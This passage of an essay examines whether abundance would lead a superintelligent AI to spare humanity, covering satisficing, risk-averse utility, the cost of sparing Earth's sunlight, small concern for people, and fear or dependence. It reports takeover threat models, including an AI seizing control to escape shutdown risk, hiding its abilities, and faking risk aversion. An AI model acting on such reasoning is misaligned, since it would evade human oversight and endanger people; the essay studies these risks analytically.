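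These models are far from satiated. If its units were dollars, the bounded agent would accept about $70 in place of a 50% chance of $20 million. Even Claude Sonnet 5 would require roughly three-quarters of the average payoff to give up a gamble. The paper suggests that the frontier models may be copying human attitudes to risk from their training data. A model's choices between gambles also may not predict what it would do with real power.

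### Settling for enough

An agent could instead *satisfice*, or accept any outcome that is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that is satisfied once it expects nine paperclips on average, for example because it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that such an agent is about as dangerous as a maximiser because, if it can rewrite itself, a very easy way to reach its target is to become a maximiser, which will never do worse on average.

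Readers objected that an agent which already expects nine paperclips has no reason to change. One of them then described a case in which the agent expects fewer than nine. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects nine. Sally can therefore meet her target by turning herself into a maximiser. Another reader replied that she could also meet it by committing to a whole plan at the start, without rewriting herself.

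Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "enough". Armstrong's agent has a target for the *expected* number of paperclips, so it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, although the agent would almost certainly end up with none. An agent whose value is capped at nine paperclips would prefer to make nine. But the capped agent is already a maximiser, and Armstrong expects it to count its paperclips obsessively, which is the red-car problem again.

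In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument like Armstrong's. They suggest that a lazy superintelligence might find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do a job itself, and conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". This doesn't show that a satisficer would build such a mind, since that is only one of many good-enough options. But like the agent in Theorem 1 that gains nothing by taking, the satisficer has no reason to avoid it either. To stay safe, an AI that made millions of such choices would have to pass over the dangerous option every time.

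A designer could address this by specifying how the agent chooses among good-enough plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim to keep certain expected totals within a target range, then use safety and performance criteria to choose among the plans that meet this aim. The criteria could in principle rule out building a maximiser, but one participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post called such a rule "very tricky" to code.

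Yudkowsky and Soares don't think training would produce stable laziness anyway. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict it would produce a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI became capable enough to do something like cure cancer and began to modify itself. Their main reason is that planning to push the world in some direction has a simpler structure than planning to push only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem but cite no experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

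### What people want when they are rich

Human beings provide a partial check because many have become far richer than their ancestors. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that three hours' work a day would then be enough for most people. He distinguished *absolute* needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from *relative* needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought that absolute needs could soon be met, but that relative ones might be insatiable.

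Rich countries have since grown roughly as much as Keynes expected, yet their full-time workers still work far more than fifteen hours a week. This doesn't prove that their absolute needs have no limit, since people also work for status, for their children, or because employers seldom offer fifteen-hour jobs. Keynes himself wrote that it would remain reasonable to seek wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to seek it for oneself, which is very close to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the limitless wish to improve the world. He also described a "purposive" person who always pushes the reward further into the future, and who loves not his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. An AI with a goal whose reward was always put off in this way would have no natural stopping point.

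Abundance doesn't satisfy relative needs, because it raises all the competitors together and there is still only one first place. Economists call something a *positional good* if people value it because others lack it, as with a seat in the front row. Suppose two companies compete to own the tallest tower in a city. Whether both towers are 50 or 500 metres high, one more metre wins and is worth as much to the winner. A lone superintelligence that wanted only to outrank humans would have nothing left to gain once it did. Several AIs that wanted to outrank one another might compete indefinitely, and taking what people owned could then be worthwhile for even a narrow lead.

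In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth used over a million real-time reports from a large sample of Americans and found no income at which well-being levelled off. It rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 went with about the same improvement as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Research on income and happiness is sometimes cited as evidence that people reach a point where they have enough, because Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that emotional well-being rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year.

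Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that the plateau does exist, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, happiness in this group stopped rising once income reached about $100,000. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it rose steadily with income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

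For most people, then, happiness appears to rise with the logarithm of income, with no visible cap. Even the plateau among unhappy people is doubtful evidence of satiation, because those on high incomes may still want relief from troubles that money can't fix. The data also compare people on different incomes, so they don't establish that money causes the difference in happiness. Happiness is also an imperfect guide to wanting, since people can want things that won't make them happier.

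Some people seem content with little, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of them lack easy opportunities rather than ambitions. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they remark that people who seem lazy will often grab all the resources they can in a board game. They also report asking people who claim to have no grand ambitions whether, given a friendly and reliable genie, they would consider wiping out malaria. This question reveals a limitless want by offering something that requires no sacrifice and harms no one, so it doesn't show that the same people would take what belongs to somebody else.

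### Building AIs that are easier to satisfy

Several recent proposals try to give AIs values under which a little is nearly as good as everything. Thornley and MacAskill recommend making AIs *risk-averse* in resources, so that they prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their ideal is the bounded shape applied to dollars. Such an agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is, whereas the logarithmic agent takes bigger risks as it gets richer.

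Bounded values are meant to make AIs cheap to pay off. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and will have nothing if it fails. If its values are linear, it will refuse any offer below half the universe. A bounded AI that thinks there is only a 51% chance of humans keeping their word will cooperate for about $394, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, the payment comes to around ten cents a day. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a less certain $394.

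Preferring $394 to a nearly equal chance of the universe seems absurd, so a clever AI might reason its way out of that preference. Thornley and MacAskill reply that these preferences are consistent. Nobody can exploit them through a series of trades that leaves the AI worse off, and the prospect of repeated gambles gives the AI no reason to start taking them. This reply answers Armstrong's worry better than a target for expected paperclips does, but it doesn't show that training can produce such an AI. Thornley and MacAskill admit that risk aversion learned on small gambles might not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, and that an ambitious AI might fake risk aversion. They also warn that a risk-averse AI whose only aim was human welfare might disobey any order that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

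Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, tested part of this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open-weight models to act as if they had been given the description. The training used open-ended situations rather than menus of numerical gambles. Two Gemma models learned the character well, while two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions still made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, the direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles near the borderline. In questionnaires, all four models also became keener on immediate rewards. Their answers about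 seeking wealth hardly changed, which fits the point that an agent can value each further dollar less and still pursue more dollars.

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues for satisfying some unintended wants, such as a wish for high scores from a grader, that would cost developers almost nothing to satisfy. Mallen compares them to hunger. Almost anyone will steal if that is the only way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can eat without stealing. But if 10% of an AI's motivation is a wish for power, satisfying the other 90% may leave that wish to drive its behaviour. Mallen treats this unfilled want, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider nearly certain, as a risk to test for. Testing may be difficult. When Mallen tried to find out what Claude Opus 4.6 wanted, it generally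 denied having preferences of its own.

Post-growth economists, who oppose making growth the goal of rich economies, would go further. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want AIs to meet several minimum standards for human well-being at once while staying below ecological limits. The upper limits matter more here than the minimums, because an AI whose only goal was to guarantee everyone enough could keep using more resources to make the guarantee more secure, like the AI with the red car. If its goal also counted excessive use of resources as a failure, it would have a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that companies have little incentive to build such an AI, because a less driven one would probably earn less.

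Payment, at least, doesn't work on an AI that is almost sure of winning. If an AI whose utility has an upper limit gives itself a 99.9% chance of taking over and trusts humans to pay with 99% probability, no sum is large enough. Even an infinite payment would be worth only 99% of that limit to it, while attempting a takeover could be worth 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim their proposal at earlier, weaker AIs, which they hope could be paid to help make the later ones safe.

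## Whether cheapness is a reason to spare the weak

An AI that always seeks more resources might still leave humanity alone if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. The Sun gives off so much light that an AI could use nearly all of it and still leave Earth its share. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky agrees that the share is tiny but denies that its size gives an AI any reason to spare it.

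Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres, 150 billion metres away. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches it is the area of this disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and he won't send that to a stranger just because he can afford it.

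A low price doesn't give someone a reason to buy something. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but so could Yudkowsky, who has far less money. Even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and any given item would probably not be among them.

The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault. He would need more than $600 billion to give everyone on Earth $77, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has, which most people find harder to refuse than a request for a gift. But these differences matter only to someone who values the people asking at least a little. An indifferent AI would apply the net-gain rule to the hole and get the same answer whether or not anyone lived on the other side.

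Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that did care about humans would need only 800 billion watts, or about 100 watts for each human body. That is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### What sparing Earth would cost

The $77 is a minimum, because Earth moves and the hole would have to move with it. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting into Earth's sunlight unless the AI steered them away or turned them edge-on. A simpler design would leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. This thin ring would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times as much as the hole. The equivalent amount for Arnault would rise from $77 to about $7 million.

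Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, the ring would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere, or $1.3 billion on the same scale, to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth. A second layer of collectors further out could recover most of that by catching the light that missed Earth.

Heat is another problem. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, modelled a sphere of solar panels around the Sun and found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, a large sphere would warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth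 by less than 3 °C. An AI that kept to this design would forgo 96% of the Sun's power, which is proportionally like asking Arnault for $163 billion.

That estimate is probably far too high, since Peters limited the design to the silicon available in the Solar System, and a superintelligence might find a cheap way to cool one small planet. Nobody knows where the true figure lies between $77 and $163 billion. An indifferent AI would pay nothing, but the price matters a good deal if the AI cares slightly.

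Sparing Earth would also delay the AI, because it would be starting from Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that burning the biosphere would let it think, design and launch its probes slightly sooner. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies out of reach.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that something leaving Earth today could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay loses about three of them. This is a tiny share, about one part in 5 billion. Ord notes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even that proportion. But an indifferent AI would get no such benefit from waiting for the sake of the people on Earth.

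The rapid industrial growth that worries Christiano could make Earth uninhabitable fairly quickly through waste heat alone. Earth absorbs a little over 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. If humanity's energy use grew a hundredfold, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 1 °C. Another hundredfold increase would about double the heat Earth has to shed and warm it by around 50 °C. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would go from the first level to the second in less than seven years.

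To keep people alive, the AI would have to grow more slowly on Earth, move its industry into space earlier, or put people in shelters. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that the delay would be less than a month and would probably be the AI's largest loss from keeping people alive. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy. That is one part in 60 billion of everything within reach, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than $3.

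The AI might also want to stop people from building a rival. Carl Shulman, who agrees with Christiano almost completely, thinks it could do this by assigning several superintelligent guards to every person, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

### How little concern would be enough

Redwood Research accepts that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. Christiano replies that even tiny preferences could outweigh the gain. He thinks killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so a preference of about that size, for or against people, would determine whether it killed them.

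The formulas used for the net-gain rule can show how much concern is needed. Suppose an agent with wealth W can spare the weak at a cost of n units, and let m be the extra value it gets from sparing them. It will spare them if

v(W − n) + m > v(W).

For the logarithmic agent, the condition is then m > ln W − ln(W − n), and the right side is very close to n/W when n is small compared with W. The agent therefore spares the weak once its wealth exceeds roughly n/m. If sparing them takes one unit of wealth and m is one millionth, the agent spares them once it has about a million units. For the linear agent, the condition is W − n + m > W. W cancels out, so the agent spares the weak only if m is greater than n.

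With n = 1 and m = one millionth, the agents from the previous section behave as follows. (Each measures m on its own scale, so the same number doesn't stand for the same strength of feeling.)

| Shape of value | Wealth above which the agent spares the weak |
|---|---|
| Linear | never |
| Logarithmic | about 1,000,000 |
| Bounded | about 922 |
| Capped at 500 | about 501 |

This version of the abundance argument works. Wealth can't give an agent a reason to care about the weak, but in three of these four cases it can make an existing concern for them decide the outcome when that concern would otherwise be too slight to matter. The exception is the linear agent, which faces the test in Theorem 3, and more wealth doesn't help it pass.

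This calculation assumes that n stays the same as the agent gets richer. Sunlight for Earth fits that assumption fairly well, but delay doesn't, because the agent loses a fixed *share* of everything it will ever reach with each month's delay. If the share is s, the logarithmic agent loses about s in value however rich it is, so it spares the weak only if m is greater than s. Wealth again doesn't affect the decision, and people's safety depends on s being very small. If s is one part in 60 billion, an m of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would be enough for the agent to spare them.

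The linear agent becomes less likely to wait as it grows richer, because it loses more by waiting the same month. It would refuse to give up a quarter of a galaxy, perhaps 25 billion stars, unless it valued humanity more than whatever it could do with those stars.

"Caring a little" can therefore mean two things. A person who gives 1% of their income to charity gives more after a pay rise, while a person who would pay up to $5 to save a tree will still pay $5 after winning the lottery. Christiano's argument works only if the AI is like the first person. He thinks people are like this, since a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year and most societies would spend more than that on all sorts of causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

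### Whether an AI would have that concern

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form messily, so it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. Its training also rewards it for being kind to people, or at least for seeming kind, and teaches it to imitate humans, who care somewhat about weaker creatures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) makes a similar argument using an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would probably save the octopuses from extinction if doing so took trivial resources and was completely safe, and an AI trained on human writing might feel much the same about people. The post acknowledges that its argument fails without this minimal concern.

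Redwood Research estimates that an AI that took over would have about an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance of being motivated enough to do so. After accounting for other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover, it estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people and has a 25% chance of killing everyone. It describes these figures as rough guesses.

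One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would have even slight concern for people at no more than 10–15%. The reader's main reason was that developers who could make an AI truly care about people, even a little, could probably also have stopped it from taking over. This is a good objection to the hope that deliberate training would produce concern, but it has less force if concern arises by accident, as Christiano thinks it did in people.

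Even real concern might not be enough. Redwood Research gives the example of an impatient AI. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would cost it 1% of what it wanted, which is about 600 million times the loss in galaxies. Several AIs racing one another might also be unable to slow down, because whichever one stopped to protect people could lose far more than a billionth of its share. And an AI might simply never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, because merely thinking about one can cost more than it is worth. (An AI that was managing an enormous industrial expansion might be better at this.)

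Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the small-concern argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another page from the supplement to their book. They suspect that an AI would not care about people at all. Humans readily come to care about things they have only heard of, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and doubt that AIs share it. If a young AI did come to care about people, they mostly expect that concern to disappear once the AI started to examine and modify itself.

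Christiano has argued with them about this at length. Evolution wasn't aimed at making people kind either, he says, and if a string of accidents made humans kind, AI training is also full of accidents. He sees no good argument that the accidents in evolution favoured kindness but those in AI training won't. Humans are the only example either side has, and one example can't justify much confidence. But claiming that an AI would have exactly zero concern for humans is much stronger than claiming it would have only a little, and it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain of the stronger claim for a system trained on human writing. However, no test could detect a concern of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in an AI.

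Other wants may also outweigh an AI's concern for people. It might slightly prefer that people live, but prefer a little more strongly that Earth become one huge computer. Or it might have picked up a goal about people during training that it could best satisfy by killing or remaking them. Abundance doesn't protect people from such motives, because it lets an AI satisfy all its small preferences easily, including the harmful ones. A dislike of two parts in a billion would outweigh the one part in a billion of concern that might otherwise save humanity. Redwood Research thinks active motives to harm people are unlikely and gives them about a 4% chance of causing extinction.

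### Concern for an altered humanity

Another difficulty is that the AI might care about something only roughly like humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love nature would change it if they could. Many would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children or the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI might likewise want to preserve people with a few improvements, just as the agent in the Bit Universe that valued ones changed the pattern 0101 to 1111.

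Suppose an AI gets value m from leaving people as they are and slightly more from an edited version of them. It might leave them alone if editing would use too much of its resources, but with abundant resources it could make the edit. In this case, abundance helps people survive but makes them less likely to survive unchanged.

An AI could also care about "people getting what they want" in ways that few people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that grants every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Another holds people to the moral views of the 2020s forever. A third counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. These are illustrations, not predictions, but they show that "a little concern" could lead to very different outcomes.

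Christiano means a more specific kind of concern. When people are kind to a cow, he says, they want that cow to get what it wants, as far as they can work that out, rather than to create the best possible cow-shaped object. An AI that felt this way about people would not want to edit them. Soares doubts that even humans are kind in this sense. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes.

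Both descriptions seem true of some people some of the time. Parents override their children's wishes, and pet owners neuter their cats, but hardly anyone would accept the same treatment from a well-meaning stranger. The small-concern argument works only if an AI's concern is mostly of Christiano's kind, which is no more likely just because sparing people would take few resources.

Treating low resource use as a reason to spare humanity may even work against the people alive now. An AI that wanted to use as little as possible would look for the least demanding way to satisfy its concern, which is unlikely to involve keeping Earth habitable. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less, and running copies of their minds on computers might take only a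 trillionth. The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an option that would take even less, in which the AI could let everyone now living die and later restart humanity from genetic data and the archives of the internet.

### Survival without power

If the AI did spare people properly, they would survive, but the AI would own almost everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this the likely result if developers stay on their current course. It doesn't expect people to live badly, because a mature superintelligence would have no use for them and so no reason to make their lives worse. Factory-farmed animals, by contrast, suffer because people want something from them. With superintelligent help, people could live about as well as their share of matter and energy allowed.

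The share people would get depends on what the AI cares about. If it only wants them to survive, it has no reason to give them more than survival requires. Suppose instead that it values their having more, and that its total value is ln(W − h) + m ln h, where W is its total resources, h is what it gives people, and m is its concern for them. The total is highest when h is almost exactly m times W, so people's share equals the AI's concern. If m is one millionth, they get a millionth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, or 20,000 galaxies. If m is one trillionth, they get a fiftieth of one galaxy, or about two billion stars.

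Under the formula, this outcome seems to hold across nearly eight powers of ten in how much the AI values people. If a month's delay is the main loss from sparing them, any concern between about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and one in a thousand keeps people alive and leaves them with no more than a thousandth of the resources. The balance therefore seems less fragile than one reader of the post thought. That reader expected the AI to let people die out if it valued them a little less, and to share real power with them if it valued them a little more.

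Whether such a future would be acceptable depends on one's values. Many people would care far more about whether they and their families lived than about who owned distant galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a cosmic tragedy if humanity ended up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a small share of resources would eventually limit how far people could develop and, in the very distant future, how long they could last.

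The post also argues that humanity need not accept so little, because it could wait, perhaps a thousand years, until it knew how to build a superintelligence that shared its interests. At Ord's rate, humanity would lose about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe by waiting a thousand years, whereas it would lose all but one part in a million by handing over to an AI that gave it one millionth of its concern.

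## Fear, trade and dependence as other reasons to harm or protect

Premise 4 of the abundance argument is that a powerful agent has no reason to harm the weak except to get what they hold. But the strong may fear the weak or depend on them. Fear and dependence can each protect people or endanger them, and wealth affects both.

### When the powerful have more to lose

A rich agent has more to lose in a fight, which should make it careful. Suppose a raid brings in one unit of resources but carries a 1% chance that the agent loses everything it owned beforehand. If its wealth is W, its expected loss is 0.01W, so an agent with linear values raids only if it has fewer than 100 units. Agents whose marginal value falls with wealth stop raiding at lower wealth, about 70 units for the bounded agent and 29 for the logarithmic one.

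This version of the abundance argument protects people even from an indifferent agent, but only if they can threaten a *share* of what it owns. If they could destroy at most 50 units, a 1% chance of that would make the linear agent lose half a unit on average, and it would raid no matter how rich it was. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the same point about AI. Unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output, the damage they can threaten becomes an ever smaller fraction of what the AI has.

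Now suppose the 1% risk comes from leaving people alone, because they might build a rival AI. The linear agent would give up to 1 unit to remove this risk if it had 100 units, and up to 10,000 if it had a million. A satiable goal doesn't protect people here, because an agent that already has all it can use may put any surplus into defence, like the AI with the red car.

Usually both risks are present. Let a be the chance that an attack ruins the agent, r the chance of ruin if it leaves people alone, and g what it gains by taking their resources. If a successful attack removes the threat for good, the linear agent attacks when

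g > (a − r)W.

With g = 1, a = 1% and r = 0.5%, the agent refrains from attacking once it has more than 200 units. If r is 2%, it attacks at any level of wealth, and the richer it is, the more it expects to benefit. As W grows, g matters less and the agent chooses almost entirely on the basis of its own safety, so people can still be in danger even when abundance has made greed irrelevant.

For a superintelligence facing humans, both risks might be tiny, and nobody knows which would be smaller. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a competing AI. A rich AI would have the resources for the guards that Shulman suggests, but an indifferent one would use them only if they took no more resources than killing and were at least as reliable. It might instead remove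 the threat by destroying every advanced computer chip and the factories that make them. People could survive that but would lose any say in their future.

The danger may also recur. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that humans have a 1% chance of shutting down in each round. Its *patience* is 0.99, so a reward one round away is worth 99% as much to it as the same reward now. If it leaves humans in control, its future is worth about 50 rounds of reward, compared with 99 if it seizes control. It would therefore give up almost 49 rounds of reward to end the risk, and an AI that earns more per round would give up more. Saklakov assumes that the seizure never fails, so a is zero and only the reward the AI must give up to seize control can deter it.

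Humans may also have reason to act first. Saklakov argues that if people know an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, they will try to shut it down before it can. Mohseni describes a slower version, in which an AI can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so people may halt its development while they still can, even if continuing could have left both sides better off. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities even if it means well, which makes it harder for people to tell which AIs to fear.

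### An AI that fears its own creations

Fear might also stop an AI from becoming powerful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a "jungle" economy in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. If an AI is stronger than everyone else and can still use more resources, it takes all the resources.

But Gans's paperclip-making AI starts out with no power. To gain any, it would have to switch on a separate AI that specialises in accumulating power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it does better to leave the specialist switched off and trade for metal. It can still build research AIs, because they have no power to take its resources.

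The main weakness of Gans's argument is the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with goals of their own. Gans admits that the result fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal. A paperclip AI that could do this would face no danger from its own creations, and it would gain power whenever the extra resources were worth more than the effort.

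The result also concerns an AI that is still weak, whereas Tipler's prediction is about AIs that can already do as they please. An AI that is afraid to build a stronger AI has just as much reason to stop people from building one.

### Four restraints on a powerful AI

Dependence gives the strong a more direct reason to protect the weak. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. Thompson argues that in each of four situations, the AI's own interests can stop it from taking everything.

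In the simplest situation, people can still punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. The AI would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than be punished. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI would harm people less than tolerating the theft. If a theft does people 5 units of harm and punishing the AI would do them 3, the AI expects punishment and buys its zinc, but if punishing it would do them 8, it expects no punishment and steals the zinc.

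The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to own property and sign contracts, to make lasting trade possible. But as Mohseni points out, they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then take only part of the zinc, because if it takes everything, people will leave and not come back. This works only if the rivals take less and the AIs don't collude.

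Competition between AIs has a drawback that Thompson doesn't model. In another part of Mohseni's paper, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, so generous AIs lose ground to greedy ones unless somebody penalises greed. Suppose generous AIs leave people 10% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the greedy AIs and confiscate 30% of what they have, greedy AIs lose 15% on average, which is more than generous AIs give up, so the generous AIs don't lose ground. If the monitors confiscate only 10%, greedy AIs lose just 5% on average and take over.

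In the third situation, people cannot leave. The AI may still have what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a ruler's stake in its subjects' future output, which gives it a reason not to take everything now. Let S be what the AI gets by looting once, s what it gets in each later round from people who no longer bother to produce much, and T what it gets each round if it only taxes them. Its patience is δ, between 0 and 1.

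Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which equals T/(1 − δ). Looting is worth S now and s in every later round, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and so

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of looting, and the denominator is how much less it gets from looting ruined people than prosperous ones. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI needs a patience of at least 4/8, or 0.5, for taxing to be worth as much as looting. At 0.5, both are worth 12. At 0.9, looting is worth 28 and taxing is worth 60.

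Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. But how patiently it acts also depends on how likely it is to stay in power. By the reasoning in Saklakov's model, an AI with a patience of 0.9 and an even chance of losing power each round should act as if its patience were 0.45, which is low enough that it loots. People who make a ruling AI fear losing power can therefore weaken its reason to look after them.

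Thompson accepts that a patient AI ruler might enslave people, but argues that it would keep them healthy, fed and educated if that increased their output. It might even commit to a maximum tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more.

Thompson's last situation is an AI that will have only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in people's future. Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and ignoring people is worth 3. The AI will pay if its patience is at least 3/5. Thompson calls this the bleakest case, although people who are paid in advance get the market price, which is better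 for them than paying tax.

The threat to stop working is effective for goods that people have yet to make, but an AI can take ore or land whether or not people keep working.

### When machines can use the land better

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient. But a ruler in the model can only trade with people, tax them or steal from them. It can't clear them off the land and use the land for its own purposes.

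Thompson's model does not include that option, but suppose the ruler's machines could produce 8 units a round on land where people now pay 6 in tax. At a patience of 0.9, the tax is worth 60 and the cleared land is worth 80, before subtracting the cost of clearing it.

| Patience | Value of looting | Value of taxing | Value of the land to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
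| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 208 | 600 | 800 |

Patience now gives a ruler more reason to remove people. If clearing the land takes 10 units, a ruler with a patience of 0.5 would net 6 from doing so, which is less than the tax would bring in, and so leaves people where they are. A ruler with a patience of 0.9 would net 70, which is more than the tax would bring in. The AI's long life therefore gives it a reason to remove people, whereas Thompson counts on it to protect them.

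Wealth brings this about by giving the ruler better substitutes for human labour. If machines were scarce, plenty of empty land elsewhere would delay this, because the ruler would send them there first. But if the ruler can keep building machines for less than the value of what each one produces, it will eventually have some to spare for the land where people live.

Thompson does give *comparative advantage* as a reason for the AI to keep human workers. Even if the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people, its computers might be worth more doing something else, such as designing spacecraft. A surgeon who cooks better than any chef in town may still eat in restaurants, because an hour of surgery pays for many meals.

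That explains why the surgeon buys dinner, but not why the restaurant keeps its building if the hospital can pay more for the site. Human workers take up land and use energy, and their output has to be worth more to the AI than any other use of that land and energy. Mohseni reports that Noah Smith, who thinks people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, allows for this exception. If more energy always means more computing, starving people and building more AI could be profitable.

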